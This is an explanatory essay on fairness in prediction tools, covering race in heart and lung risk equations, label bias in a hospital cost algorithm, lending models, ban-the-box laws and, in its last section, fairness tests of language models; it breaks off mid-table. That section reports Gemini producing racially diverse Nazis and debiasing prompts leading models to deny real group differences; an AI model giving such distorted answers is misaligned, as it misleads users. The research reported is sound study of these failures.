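Doctors and patients usually decide about statins or scans together, and one patient's choice doesn't prevent another's. But when treatment is rationed, capacity sets the threshold, often well above the point where treating and not treating are equally good. People just below the threshold would then gain a lot from treatment.

Coots and colleagues imagine that only people with a heart risk score above 12%, roughly the riskiest quarter, can get statins, although treatment is worthwhile from 7.5%. A patient with a real risk of 13% and a score of 11% now goes untreated and loses 0.13 − 0.075 = 0.055, so the loss from the two-point error in the previous example rises from 10 to 55 units per 10,000 people. With the actual risk estimates, using race would give Black patients about 80 units per 10,000 on top of the 533 they would get from the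 race-unaware model.

Part of that gain would come from other patients. If a Black patient with a 13% risk took the last place from a White patient with an 11.5% risk, the Black patient would gain 0.055 and the White patient would lose 0.04, so the total would rise by only 0.015. The 80 units therefore measure how much Black patients could lose from rationing with a race-unaware score, not how much patients as a whole would gain from using race.

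Some treatments, such as donated organs, are scarce, unlike the cheap statins in the hypothetical example. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many American states developed race-aware rules to allocate scarce drugs. The case for single thresholds and accurate scores is strongest when treatments are scarce, and so is the objection to any input that people regard as illegitimate.

### Assumptions that favour each side

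The calculation treats the race-aware models as correct, which favours using race. That assumption is doubtful for the heart equations, which overestimate present-day risk by 40% to 80%, according to Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*. Averaging race out is also a crude way to remove it. Developers would normally fit a new model and could add other information related to race, which might recover some of the lost accuracy. Coots and colleagues warn that using race can make errors worse if the recorded outcomes are biased. Their figures leave out any harm from stigma or lost trust.

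Other assumptions may understate how useful race is. The calculation values every correct treatment equally, but early detection might help some groups more than others. Coots and colleagues checked whether age could change the result and found that the people correctly selected were of nearly the same ages whether or not the model used race. They had no similar check for how well each racial group responds to treatment.

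The result also depends on the guidelines' threshold being right. If statins were worthwhile from a risk of 5%, the untreated patient with a risk of 8.5% would lose 0.035 instead of 0.01. Small losses also add up across a population. Two units per 10,000 people is 10,000 units in a population of 50 million, equal to the benefit of 10,000 correct treatments if they had no downsides.

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* also found that a diabetes model that left out ethnicity underestimated Asian patients' risk and gave them less net benefit than a model that included it. But every ethnic group did better with a model than without one.

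Even a perfect risk score can do little to reduce differences that arise after diagnosis. Black women in the United States are less likely than White women to get breast cancer, but their death rate from it is 40% higher.

### Heart risk equations without race

In 2023 the American Heart Association released new heart risk equations called PREVENT. The old equations had separate versions for Black and White people, and doctors used the White version for everyone else. The new ones leave out race and add kidney function. An enhanced version also uses the Social Deprivation Index, which depends on a patient's zip code, according to the American Heart Association's *PREVENT FAQs*.

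The index can capture some of the effects of poverty, but it gives Black and White neighbours the same adjustment. In PREVENT's test data, adding the index, a urine test and a blood sugar test together barely improved how well the equations ranked people by risk. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* notes that about 80% of the people in PREVENT's data were White, and that the developers had the index for only some of them.

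Northwestern University's *New Tool Predicts Cardiovascular Disease Risk More Accurately* (2025) reports a concern that removing race could lead to underestimating risk for people who are more likely to experience racism. Calibration figures cited in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) give this concern some support. These figures show roughly how many points actual risk rises for each point of predicted risk, so 1 is ideal.

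| | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|
| Old equations | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| PREVENT | 1.26 | 1.06 |

If these slopes hold at every level of risk, a Black adult with an old score of 10% had a real risk of about 5.6%, and one with a PREVENT score of 5% has a real risk of about 6.3%. The new scores are therefore much closer to Black adults' real risk, but they are less evenly calibrated between the two races. At the same score, a Black adult's real risk is about 19% higher than a White adult's, compared with about 8% higher under the old equations.

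The American College of Cardiology's *ASCVD Risk Estimates Using the PREVENT Equations* (2024) reports that, in a sample of 3,785 adults, average predicted risk fell from 8.0% to 4.3% overall and from 10.9% to 5.1% among Black adults.

Diao and colleagues used a national survey of 7,765 adults to estimate what would happen if doctors used PREVENT but kept the old treatment thresholds. They found that 14.3 million fewer Americans would be taking statins or have a recommendation to take them. The share would fall by 9.9 percentage points among Black adults, 8.0 among White adults, 6.6 among Asian adults and 5.1 among Hispanic adults. The change would also remove a recommendation for blood pressure drugs for 2.6 million people, some of whom are also counted in the statin figure.

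Over ten years, these changes could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes, but also 57,800 fewer cases of diabetes, which statins can cause. Because many people don't follow such recommendations, only about 5.8 million fewer people would take a statin. For every 100 of them, there would be about 1.3 more heart attacks or strokes and one fewer case of diabetes. One would expect the harms and benefits to be this close when taking a statin is about as good as not taking one, although a heart attack is usually worse than a diagnosis of diabetes.

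Diao and colleagues found no significant racial difference in the extra heart attacks and strokes, which would affect 0.062% of Black adults and 0.065% of White adults. But they calculated these figures from PREVENT's own risk estimates, which are too low, especially for Black adults. Multiplying the figures by the slopes in the table would raise them to about 0.078% for Black adults and 0.069% for White adults. This correction is rough, but it suggests that equal projected harm is weak evidence that removing race did no damage.

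Most of the 14.3 million would lose eligibility because the old equations exaggerated everyone's risk, so that number doesn't measure the harm from removing race. Much of the loss was avoidable. In Harvard Medical School's *What Will the New Cardiovascular Risk Calculator Mean for Patients?*, Diao's team called for doctors to reconsider the thresholds along with the equations. The March 2026 heart guideline did this by adopting PREVENT, lowering the main threshold for statins from 7.5% to 5%, and adding other reasons for treatment, such as kidney disease and high long-term risk in younger adults.

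Spitz and colleagues estimate that the share of adults eligible for statins rose from 39.8% to 54.3% under the new guideline. Black people made up 10.3% of the adults they studied, 8.9% of those who gained eligibility and 16.3% of those who lost it. But far more people gained eligibility than lost it, so about four times as many Black adults gained it as lost it. The estimate is uncertain, since only 80 people in the sample lost eligibility.

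The remaining miscalibration could still mean that Black adults need a higher real risk than White adults to get a treatment recommendation. If the slopes are right, a score of 5% corresponds to a real risk of about 6.3% for a Black adult and about 5.3% for a White adult. A Black adult with a real risk of 6% would then miss a recommendation that a White adult with the same risk would get. If treatment is worthwhile from a real risk of 5%, the Black adult's expected loss is only 0.01.

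### Lung function tests

A small error can matter much more when a cut-off decides who gets a job or a pension. Spirometry, the standard lung function test, measures how much air a person can blow out, both in total and in the first second. Doctors divide the result by the one expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and usually consider 80% to 120% normal. Equations published in 2012 also used race. The 2022 equations that replaced them are based on the same data but in effect average across racial groups. The American Thoracic Society recommended the change in April 2023, according to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*.

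Suppose a Black woman blows out 2.5 litres. If the old equation predicted 3.0 litres, her result is 83% of the predicted value, which is normal. If the new one predicts 3.3 litres, her result is 76%, which suggests impaired lungs.

Some of the researchers who studied PREVENT estimated the effects of the lung equations across the United States. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* discusses their analysis, and the table shows the net changes they projected.

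| | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volumes without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe impairment, among workers exposed to dust or fumes | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Lung function too low for firefighting, among the same workers | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
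| Yearly disability pay for veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

Findings of low lung volume without blocked airways would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the analysis's estimates.

The indifference argument doesn't apply to most of these decisions. A veteran whose result drops from 81% to 80% of the expected value is hardly sicker, but can become entitled to $1,991 a year. About 216,000 Black veterans could receive higher payments, and about 3% of them would get an extra $27,600 a year. A firefighter who falls just below a cut-off can lose their career.

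The same test result can also help a person in one setting and hurt them in another. A lower score may bring a Black worker earlier treatment and more compensation, but the worker may also lose a job because of it. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing a Black patient's lung cancer. Some patients would lose a chance of a cure as a result, and others would avoid an operation that their lungs could not withstand.

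We can't tell from accuracy figures which set of equations is better. The two sets were about equally good at ranking people by their risk of breathing problems, hospital stays, new lung disease and death. At the usual cut-off for abnormal results, the race-neutral equations flagged more of the Black people who had these outcomes, but also more of those who didn't. The reverse was true for White and Hispanic people.

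*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* is less favourable to race-neutral equations. When the study used its own race-neutral equations, 90% of the low-lung-volume flags for Black participants were false alarms, and the equations missed 63% of the White participants who should have been flagged. But both figures treat the race-specific result as the truth, so any disagreement counts as an error by the race-neutral equation, even where the race-specific standard makes damaged lungs look normal. The evidence that low lung function carries a similar risk of death across races is a better argument for a common standard, because it doesn't assume either equation is right.

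Hospitals are adopting that standard. Mass General Brigham's *efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* describes the hospital system's switch and a proposal to make amends to people whose disability ratings the old equations may have kept too low. But a common standard isn't enough for decisions about jobs and operations. A fire department needs to know whether an applicant can do the work safely, and a surgeon needs to know whether a patient can survive with less lung tissue. Comparing either person with an average healthy adult, whether of one race or of all races, is an indirect way to find out.

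## When the recorded outcome is itself biased

A calibrated score matches the outcomes recorded in the data, so it protects a group only if those are the outcomes that matter. Label bias occurs when a recorded outcome mismeasures the real one by different amounts in different groups. For example, doctors may miss a disease more often in people who rarely see them. Coots and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their diabetes example because the survey they used included blood tests as well as questions about past diagnoses. A model trained only on past diagnoses could have underestimated risk in groups with less access to care.

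### A calibrated score that fails a whole group

Suppose doctors at the imaginary hospital have diagnosed every sick patient in group A but only 60% of those in group B, regardless of risk. Of B's high-risk patients, 80% are sick, so 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% have a recorded diagnosis. A model that learns from these diagnoses and uses group membership gives these patients a score of 0.48. The score is calibrated to the records, but none of these patients reaches the treatment threshold of 0.5.

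Leaving out group membership would help B in this case. All high-risk patients would get the same score, (400 + 120) ÷ 750 = 0.69, and doctors would treat them. An auditor who relied on the records would see diagnoses for only 48% of B's patients with that score, and would wrongly conclude that the model exaggerated B's risk.

Equal false negative rates would help B too. If the hospital meets that requirement in the way that appears from its records to lose the least benefit, it treats all of B's high-risk patients and withholds treatment from about 143 of A's. The table gives the real net benefit of each approach.

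| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete diagnoses, one threshold | 150 | 75 |
| Biased diagnoses, model uses group | 150 | 0 |
| Biased diagnoses, model leaves out group | 150 | 75 |
| Biased diagnoses, model uses group, equal false negative rates | 107 | 75 |

If the diagnoses were complete, the same constraint would take 43 units from A and give B nothing, but because they are biased, it raises the total from 150 to 182. Correcting the diagnoses would be better still, with a total of 225.

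The constraint works here because doctors miss B's cases at random, so the recorded false negative rate matches the true one. But if doctors treat B's high-risk patients, the recorded false positive rate is 16.5% instead of the true 7.7%, because treated patients with undiagnosed disease are recorded as healthy. Equalised odds would therefore use the wrong false positive rate. If doctors had instead diagnosed all of B's high-risk cases and none of its low-risk ones, the records would show no missed cases in B, even though the hospital was missing 43% of B's cases.

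Experiments with deliberately corrupted data confirm that both kinds of check can mislead. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, scores became less calibrated to the true outcome as bias in the recorded outcome grew. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that mislabelling a disadvantaged group's positive cases increased unfairness much more than having too few of its members in the data. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests models that outline objects in pictures. When corruption in one dataset rose from 50% to 75%, the apparent gap in accuracy between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. Trying to close the apparent gap could have widened the true one.

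### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known real case is a commercial tool that American health systems use to find patients with complex illnesses and offer them extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

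The tool used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Its predictions were roughly calibrated for both races. In the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. They also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure at the same score.

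The tool's accurate predictions of cost understated Black patients' health needs because care for a Black patient cost $1,801 a year less than care for a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the gap, including poor transport, patients' mistrust and discrimination by doctors. Leaving race out of the tool's inputs didn't prevent the underestimate, probably because past costs and other claims data already reflected unequal access to care.

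The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
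| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target, without any fairness constraint, nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected and identified more illness. The tool's manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost reduced that excess by 84%.

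Obermeyer and colleagues also estimate that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients who automatically qualify from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaces healthier White patients with sicker Black patients, using their actual health, which can't be known in advance. The 26.7% from the retrained model is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The study doesn't show that anyone's health improved, because it assumes the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

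### When more information makes a score worse

The usual advice to give a model every input that improves its predictions can fail when the target is biased. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, give a condition for leaving an input out. Among people with the same values for the model's other inputs, the input must be linked to a higher recorded outcome but a lower real one, or the reverse.

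Suppose police make an arrest for half the offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter of those in another. Two people, one from each, have two past arrests, which suggests about four past offences for the first and eight for the second. If future offending tends to fall halfway between a person's past figure and an average of four, the first would be expected to commit four more offences and the second six. At the same arrest rates, that means two arrests for the first and 1.5 for the second. A model that predicts arrests and uses neighbourhood as an input will therefore rank the first person as riskier, even though the second is expected to commit more offences. Without that input, it would give them the same score.

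Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out demographic details and past costs. The smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

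This is useful when nobody can change the target but someone must still choose which inputs to remove. For crime, the choice depends on how offending differs between neighbourhoods among people with the same arrest record. Nobody observes this directly, so the researchers had to simulate offending, and the model that left out neighbourhood did better only under some assumptions. If the errors in the recorded outcome are random and unrelated to the inputs, more information still helps.

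### Unreliable inputs and missing patients

Using race can help when the outcome is reliable but an input isn't. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were slightly more likely than White participants to develop the cancer within ten years, but less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history.

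A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no measurable difference among Black participants. One likely reason is that many Black participants with no known family history had relatives with the disease, so the absence of a report was weaker evidence of low risk. A model without race could not account for this and underestimated Black participants' risk.

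Zink and colleagues added race to the model and let it change the weight given to family history. This improved calibration for both groups and raised the Black share of the riskier half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%. But the model became only slightly better at ranking Black participants by risk, giving a higher score to a person who developed cancer than to one who didn't 61.1% of the time, up from 60.8%. The researchers did not test whether the new scores would lead to more screening or fewer deaths, and they warn that adding race may not help if the outcome is biased.

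The heart failure score that assigns Black patients a lower risk may have a different problem. It predicts death in hospital, which is hard to misrecord, but the patients in its data may be unrepresentative. Coots and colleagues cite research in which having already seen one of the hospital's cardiologists as an outpatient was one of the strongest predictors of admission to a cardiology service. Fewer Black patients had seen one. The Black patients who reached specialist care may therefore have had unusually good access to doctors, and a lower risk of dying as a result.

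Suppose patients of any race have a 2% risk of dying in hospital if they have a regular cardiologist and a 6% risk if they don't. If 80% of the Black patients in the data have a cardiologist and 50% of the White patients do, their death rates will be 2.8% and 4%. A model trained on race but not on who has a cardiologist will therefore predict a lower risk for Black patients. At a hospital where only 20% of Black patients have a cardiologist, it will predict 2.8% for them when their real risk is 5.2%. Removing race from the model would give everyone a score between 2.8% and 4%, which is still too low for Black patients at that hospital.

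Coots and colleagues offer selection only as a possible explanation. If Black patients at a hospital do have a lower risk, the score correctly directs care to others who need it more. The researchers advise caution at hospitals whose patients differ from those in the original data, such as safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured people. Such a hospital needs data on its own patients.

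### What a lending rule does to later credit scores

A fairness constraint can also change the outcomes that appear in later data. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a bank whose loans raise borrowers' credit scores if they repay and lower them if they default. Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. For someone with a probability p of repaying, the expected change is

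75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

A loan helps a borrower on average when p, the probability of repayment, is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank will lend only when p is above 80%. It therefore refuses some people whom a loan would help, and a rule that makes it lend more can benefit them.

But the rule can go too far. Suppose the protected group has 100 applicants. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance.

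| Share of the group who get loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20%, the bank's own choice | up 10.5 |
| 40% | up 14.3 |
| 80% | down 0.8 |

If the bank lends to 80% of a much larger group, a rule requiring equal lending rates will push it towards lending to 80% of the protected group too, because most of its profit comes from the larger group. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can do the same kind of damage. It can also make the bank lend less to the protected group than it would have without the rule. Neither rule is always better for the group. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the lending rate that most improves the group's average score, within a limit on lost profit. In this example, that rate could be 40%.

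Label bias strengthens the case for parity in this model. If a bank underestimates the protected group's ability to repay, it lends to fewer people in that group than its own standard would justify, so pressure to lend more is more likely to help. But the model treats credit scores as a measure of well-being and assumes that a refusal does no harm.

### When more weight on fairness pays off later

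Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a fairer rule would leave both the lender and the disadvantaged group better placed. Their lender sets thresholds to minimise

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

and applies the same thresholds again after borrowers' scores have changed. Accepting someone at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If that person repays, they return as a better risk. If they default, their score may fall below the threshold, and the lender can refuse them next time. Lending slightly below the break-even point can therefore pay for itself later.

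The result depends on how the lender measures unfairness. Suppose it uses the refusal rate of the worse-served group, so that a higher λ never leads to more refusals in either group. If disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point end up costing the lender less, on average, when it accepts them than when it refuses them, there is a minimum sensible weight on fairness. For any λ below that minimum, some higher λ reduces the lender's later losses, later unfairness or both, without making either worse.

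If unfairness instead means the gap between groups, the lender may narrow it by refusing loans to more people in the better-off group. A higher λ is then sure to help only if the lender's later gain from the disadvantaged group exceeds its loss from the better-off group, and the disadvantaged group doesn't overtake the better-off one.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated both versions with American credit scores from 2003. When the lender focused on the worse-served group, every fairness weight λ below about 0.19 was a poor choice. At that weight, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580, while the threshold for White applicants didn't change. When the lender targeted the gap, the threshold for White applicants rose from about 600 to 700. The lender's later losses were then lowest with no weight on fairness. These results give lenders a practical reason to avoid levelling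 down.

But a lender's gain doesn't prove that borrowers gained. In another simulation, credit scores could fall after a default but never rise. Accepting more Black applicants made the lender's later decisions more accurate only because defaults had damaged their credit, so it was correct to refuse more of them. The researchers also accept the credit records as they are, although these may reflect past inequality, and follow borrowers for only one round of lending.

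### Requiring parity or changing the target

When labels are biased, a single threshold holds groups to different standards. In the hospital with incomplete diagnoses, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real risk of 50% in group A but 83% in group B (0.5 ÷ 0.6). Supporters of a single threshold can reply that they asked for accurate estimates of real risk, but they then have to show that the recorded outcome measures real risk.

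Equal selection rates have an advantage here because checking them doesn't require outcome data. They make most sense when the real outcome can't be measured and there is good reason to think the groups' real rates are similar. Otherwise they can do harm. Black patients made up about 12% of the patients that Obermeyer and colleagues studied but 17.7% of those who automatically qualified for extra care. Changing the target was a better remedy than equal selection rates, which would have reduced the 17.7% to about 12% even though Black patients had more chronic conditions on average than white patients (1.9 compared with 1.2).

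Whether a model satisfies a rule that no group may be made worse off also depends on the target used to measure harm. The model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, so a rule that measured harm by errors in predicted cost could have blocked it.

Even with perfect records, designers have to decide which outcome to predict. One lung cancer model predicts how many years of life a patient would gain from screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy, partly because of poverty and where they live, so Coots and colleagues note that the model's predictions may reflect those conditions as well as the benefit of a scan. An early heart risk score predicted coronary disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black people. The PREVENT equations predict both.

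Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the real outcome for a sample of people when measuring it for everyone would cost too much. The sample may be too small to train a new model, but it can help designers choose between existing ones. The imaginary hospital could test a random sample of patients from each group for the disease, whether or not they had a diagnosis, and see which score identified more of the sick patients.

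## Withholding group information in courts, hiring and language models

Courts, employers and AI companies also have rules that stop decision makers from using facts they might misuse. Some risk scores for offenders leave out sex, many job applications no longer include a question about criminal records, and some chatbots are instructed to treat every group alike. These rules can harm the people they are meant to protect, in much the same way as race-free medical formulas can. The evidence of harm is strongest in hiring, where researchers have measured callbacks and employment.

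### Risk scores that ignore sex

American probation officers use a score called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to decide how closely to supervise people convicted of federal crimes. The score leaves out race and sex. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp tested it on 14,310 offenders in a 2016 study, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. It predicted new arrests well for both sexes, but women were less likely to be arrested again than men with the same score. Among people rated a "moderate" risk, the chance of reoffending was 52% for men and 37% for women. At a given score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one.

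As with Manski's race-free averages, the error is larger for the smaller group. If women made up 15% of the moderate group, the average risk would be about 50%, which is 13 points too high for women and 2 points too low for men.

Leaving out race did not have this effect. Skeem and Lowenkamp also studied 34,794 Black and white offenders and found that a given risk score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both races, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018). Including an attribute doesn't guarantee accuracy. The score uses age but still overestimated the risk of older offenders and underestimated that of younger ones.

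These studies measured scores and arrests but did not track how officers treated women with inflated scores. These women may be supervised more closely than men with the same real risk, probably for little benefit, since low-risk people were no more likely to reoffend after federal officers began supervising them less closely.

Skeem and colleagues would keep the score but interpret it differently for men and women. One objection is that men would face stricter treatment because of their sex, which they can't control. They answer that risk is relevant to preventing crime but not to assigning blame. They cite an argument that women may fairly get lighter sanctions for their lower risk, as long as men's sanctions remain proportionate to their crimes. This answer is more convincing for supervision than for the length of a prison sentence, which is also supposed to reflect blame.

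### *State v. Loomis*

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the opposite complaint, from a defendant who objected that his score took sex into account. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and his high COMPAS scores, and sentenced him to six years in confinement and five under supervision. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

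Loomis argued that the judge had violated his right to due process by considering his COMPAS score. He objected that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because COMPAS was a trade secret, that his sentence was not individual because the score described groups of similar offenders, and that COMPAS took sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments and allowed judges to consider the score if they observe certain limits and do not let it decide the sentence. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

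The court rejected Loomis's objection to the tool's use of sex for two reasons, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that takes sex into account is more accurate. Loomis had also failed to show that the judge relied on his sex.

The first reason supports using sex in principle, but it doesn't show that COMPAS used it correctly. In the Florida data discussed earlier, women still had a lower risk than men with the same high score. A court could require evidence from the state's own records on whether a given score means the same risk for women and men, without making the company reveal its formula.

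### Hiding criminal records from employers

By 2016, more than 20 American states and over 100 municipalities had passed "ban the box" laws, according to the University of Michigan's *'Ban the Box' leads to increase in employer racial discrimination*. These laws remove the criminal-record question from job applications, although employers can still check before making a final offer. They withhold a fact about the individual, whereas a sex-blind score withholds the person's group. Employers can often still guess an applicant's race from their name.

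Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white men apply for a job, and that 30 of the Black men and 15 of the white men have a criminal record. The employer wants to interview only people with less than a 20% chance of having one. If the application has a box asking about criminal records, the employer interviews the 70 Black men and 85 white men without one. If the box is removed, the employer can use only the group averages of 30% and 15%, and so interviews all the white men and none of the Black men. Removing the box means that 70 Black men without records lose interviews and 15 white men with records gain them. Economists call judging individuals by their group's average "statistical discrimination".

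Agan and Starr's *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018) found that ban-the-box laws, which bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, greatly widened the racial gap in callbacks. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name and whether he had a criminal record. Employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call applicants without one. At companies that had to remove the box, white applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards.

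Agan and Starr think that employers were relying on exaggerated ideas about how many Black men have felony convictions. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose an employer calls back a share r of applicants with a record and 1.63r of those without one. If the employer can't see records but believes that a share q of a group has one, it will on average call back

(1.63 − 0.63q) × r

With the example's rates of 30% and 15%, hiding records would widen the gap from 7% to only about 14%. For the gap to reach 43%, employers would have to believe that about 65% of the Black applicants and none of the white applicants had a record. So the harm came mostly from employers' wrong guesses about who had a record, and accurate information about groups might have prevented much of it.

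The experiment measured callbacks rather than employment, and it can't show whether Black men as a group lost work, because those with records may have gained. Doleac and Hansen (2020) addressed this in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* by using differences in when places adopted the laws. In an earlier version of the paper, *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, they estimated that the laws lowered the employment rate by 3.4 percentage points among young, low-skilled Black men and by 2.3 points among similar Hispanic men. Doleac reports that earlier trends don't explain the result and that it lasted for several years.

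According to the Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination*, economists Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found instead that the laws help low-skilled Black workers and probably harm women. Women are less likely to have convictions, so they lose an advantage when employers can't see criminal records. The two findings about Black workers could both be right if young men lost jobs while other Black workers gained them. But places that pass such laws may differ in other ways from places that don't, so neither estimate is as reliable as the experiment. We can be fairly confident that employers in the experiment discriminated more after the box disappeared, but the effect on Black employment overall is much less certain.

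### Banning credit checks

Some employers also look at applicants' credit reports. Black Americans have poorer credit on average, so banning these checks ought to help them if employers simply prefer good credit. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2025) compared workers covered by state bans with workers who were not, across places, dates and types of job. The bans lowered the job-finding rate of Black job seekers by 3 percentage points. They also raised the rate at which Black new hires involuntarily left their jobs, by 4 points according to an earlier version of the paper.

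Bartik and Nelson argue that a ban on credit reports does the most harm to people about whom employers have little other good information. They estimate that interviews and other screening tools are less reliable for Black applicants, which makes credit reports more valuable to these applicants even if their reports are worse on average.

To see how this works, suppose that workers' ability varies with a variance of 1. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. If an employer's signals have a total precision of P and independent errors, the share of the variation in ability that the employer can detect is

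P ÷ (1 + P)

Let a credit report have a precision of 1 for everyone, and an interview a precision of 1 for white applicants but 0.25 for Black applicants. The ban then has these effects:

| | With credit reports | Without credit reports |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 67% | 50% |
| Black applicants | 56% | 20% |

After the ban, the employer sees nearly all Black applicants as average. If it hires only people who seem clearly better than average, it will hire few Black applicants, including few of the best. The rise in lost jobs fits this account. If employers had only become more prejudiced, they would probably have hired fewer but stronger Black applicants, and those workers should have been less likely to lose their jobs.

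Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *No More Credit Score*, found that bans on employer credit checks helped the people they were most directly meant to help. Employment rose in the areas with the lowest credit scores, especially in better-paid and government jobs. But employers also began asking for more education and experience, and Black workers and people under 22 did relatively worse. They note that the wider evidence on screening is mixed. Employers who check criminal records are more likely to hire Black workers, but some research finds that more checking doesn't help people with clean records from groups with high incarceration rates.

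### When a language model should treat groups differently

Language models raise a different problem because users often ask them directly about groups. In early 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

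In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a wider habit of treating any distinction between groups as bias. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They then built eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of each set and the same in the other half.

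Four of the eight sets of questions concern facts. One question is which headgear a shop with a no-hats rule might forbid a job applicant to wear. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion. The other four sets concern values, such as which of two stereotypes is more harmful or whether an occupation needs more Black workers.

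Wang and colleagues use two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated the same)

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions that call for a distinction between groups and 1,000 that don't. A model that answers 700 of the first set correctly but singles out a group in 300 of the second has a difference awareness of 70% and a contextual awareness of 700 ÷ (700 + 300), which is also 70%. A model that always answers "treat them the same" has a difference awareness of zero. Random guessing gives about a third on both measures.

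Wang and colleagues ran new fairness tests on ten language models in late 2024. The two models that did best on older fairness tests, with nearly perfect scores, rarely scored above 75% on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers then tried common debiasing prompts, such as asking for an unbiased answer that doesn't rely on stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to make them where they shouldn't.

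### Tests of newer models

In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the value questions in October on newer models. The table gives difference awareness before and after the researchers asked the model to answer again without bias or stereotypes.

| | GPT-5.6-Luna | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
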